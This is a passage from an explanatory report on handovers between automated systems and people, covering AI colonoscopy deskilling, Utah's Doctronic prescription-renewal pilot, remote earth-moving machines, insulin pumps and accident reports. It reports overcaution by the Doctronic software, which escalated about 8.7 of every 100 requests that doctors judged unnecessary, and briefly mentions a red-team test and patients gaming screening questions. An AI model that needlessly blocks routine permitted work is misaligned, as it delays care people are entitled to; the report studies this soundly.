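A three-year study at one Japanese centre, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), also found no decline in adenoma detection during procedures without AI. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas at the start seemed to improve. In a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East were concerned that doctors had found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths.

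The Japanese researchers answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers in one group and 16 in the other. The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so the researchers thought the software was unlikely to have made a doctor overlook them, and that undetected differences between the patients were a more plausible explanation. Both sides agree that nobody yet knows whether the AI prevents cancers from appearing after a colonoscopy.

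Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, a trial in which the same doctors work both ways will exaggerate AI's benefit. In their own data, AI appears to raise the adenoma detection rate from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the rate was 28.4% before AI was introduced.

This cannot be the whole explanation for the benefits in other studies. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Doctors at 42 hospitals with the AI software found significantly more adenomas than doctors at 97 other hospitals without it.

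MASAI could have the same weakness, because its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with or without AI. However, there is little sign of it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the detection rate under standard reading as 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,000 women, and the rate was 5.0 in the whole trial.

### Why loss of skill would weaken the backup

In the worked example from the theory of deferral, deferring to people reduced errors only if they erred on fewer than 17.5% of the cases they received. Suppose that doctors miss 10% of the lesions in deferred cases when a hospital introduces a deferral policy, and that they make no other errors. The fall in detection in the Polish study, taken at face value, was about 21% in relative terms. The same relative fall would raise these doctors' error rate to 29%, and deferring to them would then add errors.

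The colonoscopy studies may not predict the size of this effect, because the doctors in them still examined every patient. Under a deferral policy, the machine would handle routine cases alone, so doctors would get no practice with them. But doctors would get more practice with difficult cases and could not rely on the machine's answer. None of these studies measured the effect of either change.

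A loss of skill could also go unnoticed for a long time, because results with the AI might stay good while the doctors' unaided ability declined. The decline would show only when the software failed and every case went to the doctors at once.

Mori told Scientific American that there is no established way to prevent this kind of loss. Clinics can at least measure it by turning the AI off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish ones did, and tracking each doctor's results for years instead of months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a clinic would also need roughly 800 procedures without AI in each period, far more than one doctor is likely to do in three months.

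## Systems in supervised use

Some systems that hand decisions or control to people are already in everyday use outside research studies. In Utah, AI software renews prescriptions while doctors check it. Remote operators can take over certain earth-moving machines, and some insulin pumps return control to the patient.

### What Doctronic may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. The software can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

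The original list had 192 drugs in nine classes, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It left out controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

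Patients prove their identity and photograph the bottle or an old label. After the software checks the pharmacy records, patients say why they take the drug, whether it works, and whether they have had side effects. They also answer questions about other medicines, allergies and recent changes in their health.

The software must escalate a case to a doctor if the answers conflict, the case falls outside its guidelines, or the drug may be causing complications. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic physician after the software has approved it. A case that the software should have escalated may therefore still reach a doctor, although the pharmacist may have little more information about the patient than the software does.

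### Three phases of review

| Phase in the signed agreement | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state later changed the rule for leaving phase one. Each group of medications now advances separately, only after 250 prescriptions in that group and the state's approval. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) described a similar rule in January, so the pilot may never have worked exactly as the signed text specified.

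The new rule is stricter. If the groups match the nine classes on the drug list, doctors would check at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group had advanced. But a group can contain drugs with very different risks. The list puts aspirin in the same class as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, so the software could qualify to renew blood thinners largely by renewing aspirin.

The agreement also lists how often the software agrees with doctors as a benchmark, but it sets no minimum rate, so the state has to judge whether the results are good enough.

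Phase two is a much bigger change than the table suggests, because a patient may already be taking the drug when a doctor finds a mistake. The agreement sets no deadline for these later reviews. A newer Utah pilot, in which Nolla Health's software prescribes acne creams, requires daily reviews at the same stage, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

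In phase three, the sample may be too small to reveal a problem quickly. Suppose the software handles 1,000 renewals a month and gets 20 of them wrong. A 5% sample would contain one of those errors on average, and none in more than a third of months.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results for the first five months of the pilot. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations, and called the other escalations overly cautious.

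| Software's decision | First doctor's view | Cases per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 65.5 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6.5 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19.3 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 8.7 |

On these figures, nearly nine of every 100 requests were unnecessary deferrals and up to 6.5 were missed deferrals. The second figure is an upper limit because a doctor's wish for more information does not show that the renewal was wrong.

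An unnecessary deferral makes patients wait. According to the state's data sheet, reproduced in part in the economics blog post *Doc in a Box* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), these patients got a telehealth appointment with a human clinician. That is a reasonable fallback if the appointment comes before their pills run out.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The system could then also approve cases that doctors wanted to see. If the change eliminated half of the unnecessary escalations but also a tenth of the appropriate ones, it would save about four appointments and add about two missed deferrals per 100 requests.

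The state has said it is in no hurry to make the software less cautious. According to its published guidance, agreements give companies no incentive to escalate less. However, each escalation takes a doctor's time, so a company that employs the doctors would presumably still save money by escalating less often.

### The remaining 9%

The first doctor did not approve 9% of the recommended renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* says only that the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Fierce Healthcare adds that a second doctor reviewed these cases and usually thought the request unnecessary. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

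The accounts are compatible. Of every 100 renewals the software recommended, the first doctor approved 91, the second approved about six more, and neither approved the last three.

The 97% is a generous measure because only the disputed cases got a second opinion. If a second, equally strict doctor had also reviewed the 91 approvals, that doctor would have questioned about six of them, so both doctors would have approved only 85 of the 100 renewals.

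Under the same assumption, the two doctors would have agreed with each other on 88 cases, including 85 that both approved and three that both questioned. That is a fairer standard for the software, whose 91% agreement with one doctor is about as good. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, likewise reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

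This is a good early result, but the reviewers worked for Doctronic. They also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so if the software had failed to ask about a fainting spell, they would probably not have known about it. A harder test would have independent doctors interview a random sample of patients without seeing the software's recommendation.

The number of cases matters too. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives it, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the 91% came from 100 recommended renewals, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 95%. With 1,000, it would run from about 89% to 93%.

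The state has begun an independent evaluation and plans to have a third party validate the reported data. This answers part of the criticism in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which objected in March that the pilot had no plans for independent evaluation.

### Safety reports and the red-team test

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In cases where its software and doctors disagreed, Doctronic had rated the risk as ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

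A doctor had to authorise every prescription during those months, so the record of no reported serious harm applies to the software and a doctor together. It is not evidence of how the software would perform alone. The record also covers only a few months, and harm would appear in it only if someone noticed the harm and connected it with a renewal.

An outside red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a system fail, found potential vulnerabilities that the state's summary does not describe. The summary concludes that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the software from supplying controlled substances.

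A hard stop is good protection because it does not depend on what the patient types. The screening questions offer less protection because a patient who learns which answer leads to a doctor can give the other one, and a patient who badly wants a drug has a reason to do so. The patients most likely to get around the deferral policy may therefore be ones a doctor ought to see.

### What the software does not know

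In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's health records. The software relies on a database of dispensed drugs and on what the patient reports. Health records could also contain blood tests, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, or a hospital's note that the patient should stop taking the drug.

This gap affects the deferral rule because the software can escalate a warning sign only if the sign appears in its input, and a patient may not know that last month's blood test was abnormal.

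According to the memo, ordinary renewals often rely on limited information too. Doctors covering for colleagues approve long queues of requests, and Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills of some drugs without contacting the prescriber. About 22% of adults in Utah had no primary care provider in 2023, so strictly requiring records could exclude people the service might help most.

But the comparison has limits, as the memo acknowledges. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Doctronic also renews long-term treatments, for which changes in a patient's records matter most.

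The Office recommended a compromise. Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, and it would record the reasons of those who declined. The Office argued that a strict rule would add little safety because the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This argument is hard to accept, because the same memo proposes blood tests for patients taking several drugs on the list:

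- For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the software would ask about bleeding, recent surgery and other risks before every renewal, and any positive answer would send the case to a doctor. Patients would also need current laboratory results and a doctor's visit at about 90 days.
- For steroids such as prednisone, the software could not renew short courses alone. Long-term users would see a doctor at 60 days and every three months after that.
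- For chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure, patients would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at 90 days.

These rules send patients to a doctor on a schedule, regardless of the software's confidence and even when nothing seems wrong. This helps with problems the software cannot detect.

The memo also proposed changes to Doctronic's terms of service, which had stated that the company could not be liable for malpractice and had capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's slides list changes to the pilot, including clearer liability terms, better use of health records and new procedures for certain drugs.

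### Objections from doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs. They warned that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

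Speaking personally, the board's chair, Alan Smith, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that patients' circumstances had often changed after six months. He gave the example of a patient taking a blood thinner who develops a stomach ulcer, which makes the same prescription dangerous.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, Doctronic similarly cited its safeguards and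 the doctors' continuing role.

The state's main argument applies only to phase one. The purpose of the later phases is for doctors to stop checking renewals in advance, and the argument does not address the board's concern about what happens then.

Other groups shared that concern. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions made without proper oversight from doctors put patients at risk. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the call for suspension. The American College of Physicians took a narrower position, opposing autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective.

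Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded evidence about renewals before the launch. Doctronic had a study by its own scientists, but it tested diagnosis rather than renewals. In 500 telehealth consultations, the system's main diagnosis matched the doctor's about 80% of the time.

According to Stanford Law School, doctors use an expiring prescription as a chance to see the patient and check for other illnesses, so an AI system could decide every renewal correctly and still cause harm by removing that visit. Utah limits the number of refills between visits, so the size of the effect depends on how strict that limit is.

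Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI in medicine, attributed much of the doctors' opposition to economic interests. Doctors may have such interests, but this does not address Smith's example of the patient with an ulcer.

### The pilot in late 2026

Fierce Healthcare described the pilot as still in phase one about seven months after its launch, although The Philadelphia Inquirer had reported in July that Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon. The published results therefore come from a period when renewals needed human approval before release.

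The initial agreement ended in October 2026. Doctronic could ask the state for an extension, but neither the state's published guidance nor ASCO AI in Oncology's October report on newer pilots records a decision. The state and the licensing board have since set up a working group on AI, and the board's members now comment on new proposals.

The pilot's benefit to patients is also still unproven. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) included a promise to track whether people got their medicine on time and kept taking it. Three months after the pilot's launch, the state had only anecdotes about benefits, such as round-the-clock service and support for several languages, and had scheduled most of the relevant measurements for later phases.

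### Earth-moving machines with a remote operator

Companies that automate earth-moving machines publish much less about how often people step in. Their products also divide the work in different ways.

Teleo, a Californian company, adds cameras, computers and a radio link to existing machines. An operator at a desk drives a wheel loader by video for difficult work such as filling the bucket. The software handles repetitive trips between the same places, during which the operator can attend to another machine. Most of these handovers are planned, so the operator knows what the machine will need next. An unplanned handover, such as when a machine has slipped or lost its position, would be harder to handle.

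Caterpillar sells remote-control stations for dozers, excavators and other machines. Its semi-autonomous mining dozers push material along planned paths. One operator can supervise several of them and take over when necessary, and a machine stops if its radio link fails.

Built Robotics equipped excavators to dig trenches inside a virtual boundary. Workers set up the job, and the machine stops if its sensors detect someone too close. A person then has to find out why it stopped before restarting it.

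Bedrock Robotics, founded by former engineers of the self-driving car company Waymo, also converts existing excavators. In late 2025, it reported that its machines had moved about 65,000 cubic yards of material at a large building site under human supervision, loading it into human-driven trucks.

The volume Bedrock reported shows that the machines could do useful work, but it gives almost no indication of how much help they needed. If each bucket held 3 cubic yards, the job took about 21,700 loads. One intervention in every 1,000 loads would mean about 22 interventions, and one in every ten would mean more than 2,000. Either number is compatible with that volume.

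The number of machines one person can supervise depends on how often several need help at once. Suppose each machine needs help 10% of the time, independently of the others. With four machines, two or more would need help at once about 5% of the time. With eight, this would rise to 19%. In practice, problems would often coincide, because heavy rain or a failed radio mast affects every machine on the site. The limit on machines per supervisor should therefore be based on how many need help in the worst hour rather than in an average one.

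Caterpillar has also reported that its autonomous mining trucks have hauled billions of tonnes without a lost-time injury. However, the trucks run on roads that mines largely close to pedestrians, while building sites have people on foot and layouts that change daily. Removing drivers from the cabs also means fewer people could get hurt, even if the handovers work badly.

A more useful record would count interventions per operating hour and separate those the machine requested from those the supervisor started. California required similar reports from companies testing self-driving cars. Even these counts can mislead, because a company can lower them by telling supervisors to wait longer or by choosing easier jobs. The façade-drilling robot, for example, failed far more often when something blocked most of its view.

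### Insulin pumps that return control to the patient

When an insulin pump hands over control, the patient takes over, and may be asleep, at school or driving. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which American regulators approved in 2016, was the first commercial pump to adjust background insulin automatically. A sensor under the skin estimated the patient's glucose every five minutes, and the pump changed the flow of insulin in response. Patients still had to request insulin for meals.

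The pump left automatic mode if glucose stayed too high for too long, for example above 300 milligrams per decilitre for an hour. It could also leave if the sensor readings stopped or the patient did not answer a request for a finger-prick test. In some of these cases, it first delivered insulin at a fixed, cautious rate for up to 90 minutes while it waited for the patient. It then returned to manual mode and followed a schedule the patient and doctor had already programmed.

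This is a better fallback than stopping, because people with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin. But the repeated requests burdened patients, and many stopped using the automatic mode.

In the 2016 study that supported approval, Richard Bergenstal and colleagues found that 124 people spent a median of 87% of their time in automatic mode over three months. People used automatic mode less in ordinary care. Cari Berget and colleagues reported in 2020 that 92 children and young adults at a Colorado clinic spent about 66% of the first month in automatic mode and 51% of the sixth. Laurel Messer and colleagues at the same clinic found that 30% of young users had stopped using automatic mode within six months.

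Adults had difficulties too. Rayhan Lal and colleagues at Stanford University followed 79 children and adults who had started using automatic mode, and about a third stopped within a year. Sensor problems were the most common reason.

These studies show that a deferral policy can fail even if each request is defensible. A patient who gets tired of alarms and finger-prick tests may turn the automatic system off and lose its help when it works well. The average share of time in automatic mode can also hide this burden. Someone who spends 80% of the day in automatic mode may have left it once for a long period or ten times briefly, and ten exits would be much more disruptive.

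Newer insulin pumps are designed to leave automatic mode less often. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G adds automatic correction doses and has fewer conditions that force it into manual mode. Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ system falls back on the programmed insulin rate if sensor readings stop, then resumes automatic adjustment when they return, without the patient having to restart it.

### What a comparison group adds

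An insulin pump's records can show how long it stayed in automatic mode, why it left that mode and what the patient's glucose did afterwards. They can also reveal a practical fault, such as a sensor that fails every night, but they are weak evidence of how much the automatic mode helps.

If the 670G left automatic mode because glucose had been high for hours, the next manual period began with high glucose. Comparing the two modes would then make manual control look worse than it was. People who use automatic mode most may also be better at counting carbohydrates and answering alarms, so comparing heavy and light users could make automatic mode look better than it is.

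In a study published in 2021, Bergenstal and colleagues gave 113 teenagers and young adults Medtronic's 670G insulin pump system and a newer Medtronic system for 12 weeks each, in random order. Daytime glucose was too high 37% of the time with the 670G and 34% with the newer system. The improvement was modest, but differences between users could not explain it because the same people used both systems.

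In a trial published in 2019, Sue Brown and colleagues randomly assigned 168 people to Control-IQ or to a pump and sensor without the same automation. Over six months, the share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. The comparison makes it less likely that some of the rise came from the extra attention people receive in a trial.

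Utah could get similar evidence by randomly assigning some requests to ordinary doctors and comparing missed doses, harmful interactions and hospital visits. The state acknowledges in its memo that nobody knows how people who choose the service differ from other patients. They may be healthier and more comfortable with technology, or they may be unable to get an appointment.

Moving medications into phase two one group at a time could also allow a comparison with the groups still in phase one. But if the state moves the best-performing groups first, those groups would probably look safer whatever the effect of the change. The state could avoid this by choosing the order at random among groups that have already met the safety requirements.

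Earth-moving companies could run a simpler test by alternating automated and ordinary shifts on the same site. They would need to record damage, near misses and the supervisor's time as well as earth moved, because a machine that digs quickly may need so much help that it saves no labour.

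## Accident and failure reports

Accident reports cover failures that are too rare to appear in most trials. Pham reported in *AUA 2025* (2025) that surgeons using da Vinci robots switched to another technique in only 0.05% of operations in 2022. A trial of 200 operations would have a 90% chance of including no such cases. Investigators can also work out who was in control at each moment of a real emergency, even when the people involved did not know.

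Some of the best-documented handover failures come from transport and nuclear power. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before it. The fastest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed 1.9 seconds to resume control, so the alert came far too late to help.

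*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts a more confused handover. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot gave control to two junior pilots. One pulled the nose up, which stalled the aircraft, while the other pushed it down. Neither could feel what the other was doing. Whenever the nose came down, the stall warning started again, because the sensor readings had returned to the range the computer accepted. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots had enough time to recover, but they had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft.

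At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took over from an automatic system that was working correctly. They shut off emergency cooling pumps because the control room had no direct gauge for the water level and the readings they relied on were misleading. Better handover requests would not have prevented this, because the system had not issued one.

### Switching methods during robotic surgery

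The da Vinci robot copies a surgeon's hand movements on a smaller scale inside the patient. If it fails, the surgeon can convert, which means finishing the operation by ordinary keyhole or open surgery. The surgeon is in control before and after a conversion, so data on conversions are evidence about switching methods under pressure, not about an AI system's judgement. However, the robot detects some of its own faults, and the most serious ones force the team to stop using it.

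*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports to the FDA's database of medical device problems from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. Surgical teams restarted the robot in 334 cases, switched to non-robotic surgery in 780 and rescheduled the operation in 270. Some cases involved more than one of these.

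System errors and video problems appeared in 7.4% of the reports but accounted for 59% of the conversions. When instruments moved unexpectedly or stopped working, teams converted in only 8.6% of cases, perhaps because they could often replace the instrument and continue. Hardware failures were also the most common problem in robot-assisted hip replacement. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found them in 304 of 546 reported events.

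In one case that Alemzadeh and colleagues examined, the surgeon waited too long. A failed electronic part had caused an error from which the robot could not recover, and the surgeon decided to operate the camera by hand instead of converting. The operation became very long, the gas that held the patient's abdomen or chest open escaped, and the patient was injured. The researchers blamed poor training and troubleshooting procedures as well as the surgeon's decision.

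Reported conversions were about three times as common in heart, chest, head and neck surgery (89.7 per 100,000 operations) as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery (29.2 per 100,000). Operations in the first group are more complex, and surgeons in those specialties used the robot less often. A backup plan that works for a routine operation may not be adequate for a harder one.

Three newer sources give very different rates. *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) analysed 66,651 reports to the same FDA database. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled 25 published studies. Paciotti also presented a separate analysis of the manufacturer's own records, which Pham describes.

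| Source | Operations | Conversions per 100,000 | Abandoned or rescheduled per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA reports, 2000–2013 (Alemzadeh and colleagues) | 1.7 million | 45 | 15 |
| FDA reports, 2015 to mid-2025 (Hsieh and Huang) | 15.9 million | 22 | 2 |
| Published studies to 2024, malfunctions only (Paciotti and colleagues) | 3.3 million | 90 | not given |
| Manufacturer's records, 2022 (Pham) | 1.8 million | 50 | 70 |

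The rate of abandoned operations is more than 30 times higher in the manufacturer's records than in the recent FDA reports. The two sources cover different years and may define an abandoned operation differently, but the gap is so large that hospitals probably never reported most of these cases to the FDA. Older studies from individual hospitals found even higher rates. Alemzadeh and colleagues cite an average of 900 malfunction-related conversions per 100,000 operations, about 40 times the rate in the recent FDA reports.

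Reported conversions halved between the first FDA analysis and the second. The drop could reflect improvements in robots and surgeons, or a change in reporting. The 15.9 million operations also appear to be a worldwide total, and problems in foreign hospitals may be less likely to reach an American database.

Hsieh and Huang also found that reports of conversion were 9.4 times as common for the single-port da Vinci SP as for the X and Xi models. This could be because the SP is harder to use, because surgeons choose it for different operations, or because they report its problems more often.

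### Robot failures at disasters

Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, has kept records of robots at disasters since 2001. In Emergency Management's *How Robots Are Changing Disaster Response and Recovery*, she said that 13 failures had ended missions at the 34 disasters she had studied, and that human error caused about 51% of failures. ACM's *Disasters*, an outline of one of her talks, puts the share at 50% for 2001 to 2013.

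Neither figure is possible for 13 failures, since six would be 46% and seven would be 54%. The percentages may come from a slightly different set of cases. Even if the true count was seven out of 13, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 25% to 81%.

Murphy said in the interview that the underlying error was often the designer's, because the interface did not give the operator the information needed to make a better decision. The same failure could therefore be classified as a human error or a design fault.

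Two analyses of drone flights after Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022 show how much counts of human error depend on the definition used. *Quantitative Data Analysis* (Manzini, Murphy and Merrick, 2023) covered 281 flights over a week and listed two failures by human operators. *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Murphy, Manzini and Peres) examined the first four days and found 51 human errors.

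| What counts at Hurricane Ian | Human error |
|---|---|
| Failures listed for the whole week | 2 of 5 |
| Missions with at least one error, first four days | 31 of 34 |
| Missions that failed because of an error, first four days | 4 of 34 |
| Damage to aircraft because of an error, first four days | none |

Most of the 51 errors did not involve flying. Crews returned from 27 missions with wrongly labelled files, which delayed maps and videos that commanders needed for their evening planning. Such delays can matter a great deal in a rescue, but labelling errors aren't evidence that people are bad at taking control of drones. The logs recorded almost nothing about mistakes during flight, so the true number of piloting errors could be much higher.

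The two analyses classify the same fault differently. Software on some drones tilted the camera towards the horizon instead of pointing it straight down, which made the images useless for mapping. Manzini and colleagues listed this as a software problem that affected two missions. Murphy and colleagues counted three missions and treated them as human errors, because the pilots did not notice the tilt or fly again with different software. Counting those three missions as software failures would reduce the missions lost to human error from four to one.

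Both descriptions are reasonable. The drones followed the correct route, so the pilots may have assumed everything else was working. The tilt was obvious on their screens, but nothing prompted them to look. Each failure wasted a day of mapping, and a simple automatic check of the camera angle might have prevented it.

In *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies*, Murphy describes other cases that are hard to classify. At the Kilauea volcano in 2018, a tired crew flew the same mapping mission three times because the first two flights did not record images correctly. The crew assumed that someone had made a setup mistake, but a software fault was also possible. Later that year, after Hurricane Michael, two crews sent drones into the same area at the same height. One crew noticed and changed altitude in time to prevent a collision, while the other may never have known about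 the danger. A record of crashes would not include this near miss.

Knowing the type of error would help designers choose a remedy. Carlson (2004) found in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* that slips, where someone attempts the right action but does it wrongly, were more common than mistakes, where the plan itself is wrong. Clearer controls should help more with slips, and better training with mistakes. Researchers cannot tell slips from mistakes in the Hurricane Ian logs because the logs do not record what the pilots intended.

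### Injuries on building sites

No official investigation of a failed handover from an AI system to a person on a building site appears to be public. This is weak evidence that such handovers are safe, because few autonomous machines work on building sites and American injury records have no standard code for robots. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) explains that Washington State's investigators find cases involving robots by searching injury records for keywords.

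Investigations of remote-controlled machines are the closest substitute. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Workers Severely Injured Using Demolition Robots* describes an operator who was using a robot with a hydraulic arm to demolish a ventilation system. He wore the robot's wired controller at his waist.

| State of the machine | What people did |
|---|---|
| Ready to move | The operator repositioned it and prepared to lower an outrigger, one of its stabilising legs. |
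| Still ready to move | He reached for the power cable without pressing the emergency stop. |
| Moving | His controller bumped against the machine, which pinned him to the wall. He lost consciousness. |
| Not responding to the controller | A co-worker found him and tried to move the machine. |
| Without power | Workers pushed it with a small loader and freed him after several attempts. |

The operator had stopped driving the robot, but it was still accepting commands and could not distinguish a bump from a deliberate movement of the controls. A controller that worked only while the operator held down a separate switch might have prevented the accident.

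The rescue also depended on someone else taking over, and the first attempt failed. The operator usually worked with a partner but was alone that day. The investigators do not explain why the controller stopped working. Cutting the power made the machine safe to approach but did not release him. Stopping is therefore a poor fallback when a machine is already pressing on someone, and workers also need a way to reverse or lift the machine.

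In the second accident, the front outrigger of a demolition robot came down on its operator's foot. He was still conscious and used the controller to raise the outrigger. His 23 years of construction experience had not prepared him for this hazard, and he had only five days of experience with the machine.

A fatal accident at a water-bottling warehouse in 2015 was closer to a failed handover between automation and a person. According to Schoonover and colleagues, a driverless forklift detected an obstruction, sounded an alarm and stopped. Investigators believe a worker then knelt under the raised forks to remove a piece of plastic. He had not pressed the emergency stop, so the forklift restarted automatically once the plastic was gone, and the forks crushed him.

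The forklift had requested help and received it, but then resumed work without checking that the person had finished. Requiring the worker to press a restart button from outside the danger area would have been much safer than relying on everyone to remember the emergency stop. Unexpected movement is an old problem. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) cites a finding that it caused most accidents involving industrial robots.

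### Why accident reports cannot give a failure rate

The failure rate of handovers is

failed handovers ÷ (failed handovers + successful handovers)

Accident reports cover some failed handovers and almost no successful ones, so the failure rate can't be calculated from them alone. Suppose investigators know of ten failed handovers. The failure rate is 1% if there were 1,000 handovers altogether, but 0.001% if there were a million. If people reported only one failure in five, both rates would be five times higher.

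The forklifts at the warehouse may have stopped for obstructions thousands of times before the fatal accident. It would help to know how often workers had cleared an obstruction unharmed without pressing the emergency stop. If most workers did this routinely, reminding them of the rule to press it would probably achieve little, and the automatic restart would be the main problem.

Surgical records are better because they include the number of operations. In the manufacturer's records, 2.45% of operations had at least one system alert. If every conversion and abandoned operation followed an alert, surgeons finished about 95% of the operations with alerts using the robot.

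But a conversion is not necessarily a failure, because converting early may protect the patient. A hospital that converts more often could be safer than one whose surgeons persist with a faulty robot. None of these sources includes a count of the most important failures, which are operations in which surgeons converted badly, converted too late, or did not convert when they should have.

The share of failures due to human error has a similar weakness. People may also have rescued many missions, as the crew that avoided the collision after Hurricane Michael did. So even if people caused half of the failures at disasters, robots would not necessarily have failed half as often without them.

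### Who gets the blame

The person who was supposed to take over often gets the blame for an accident. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, even if they had little real control.

Part of her argument concerns how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the failure officially counts as human error, although decades of research show that people are bad at taking over at the last moment in an emergency. American rules also make the pilot responsible for the whole flight, however much of it the software controls.

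The Uber accident partly supports her argument. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the Volvo's own automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

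However, the driver had some control. The safety board found that she had been looking at her phone and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. A person who ignores a job they could have done deserves some of the blame, even if the company made the job unusually hard to do well.

Elish discusses a counterexample to her own argument. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the public blamed its software and manufacturer instead of the technicians. She suggests that people are more likely to blame the operator straight after a highly publicised accident, before a full investigation. Her argument is about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. A few famous accidents cannot show how often the blame is misplaced.

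Survey experiments partly support her. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues found that people blamed a human driver more than an automated car when the two shared control and both made mistakes.

Tom Lawton and colleagues similarly warned in 2024 that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI. A doctor who makes the final decision may be legally responsible for following a faulty recommendation, even with no way to check how the system produced it. For example, a doctor who approves a Doctronic renewal relies on information the software gathered from the patient.

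One reply is that liability gives doctors a reason to check the AI's work, so removing it could make approval even more of a formality. But liability can also encourage doctors to agree with the AI. In a study published in 2021, Kevin Tobia and colleagues had about 2,000 American adults judge doctors in hypothetical malpractice cases. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. Fear of a lawsuit might therefore discourage doctors from overruling the AI, even when they have good reason to.

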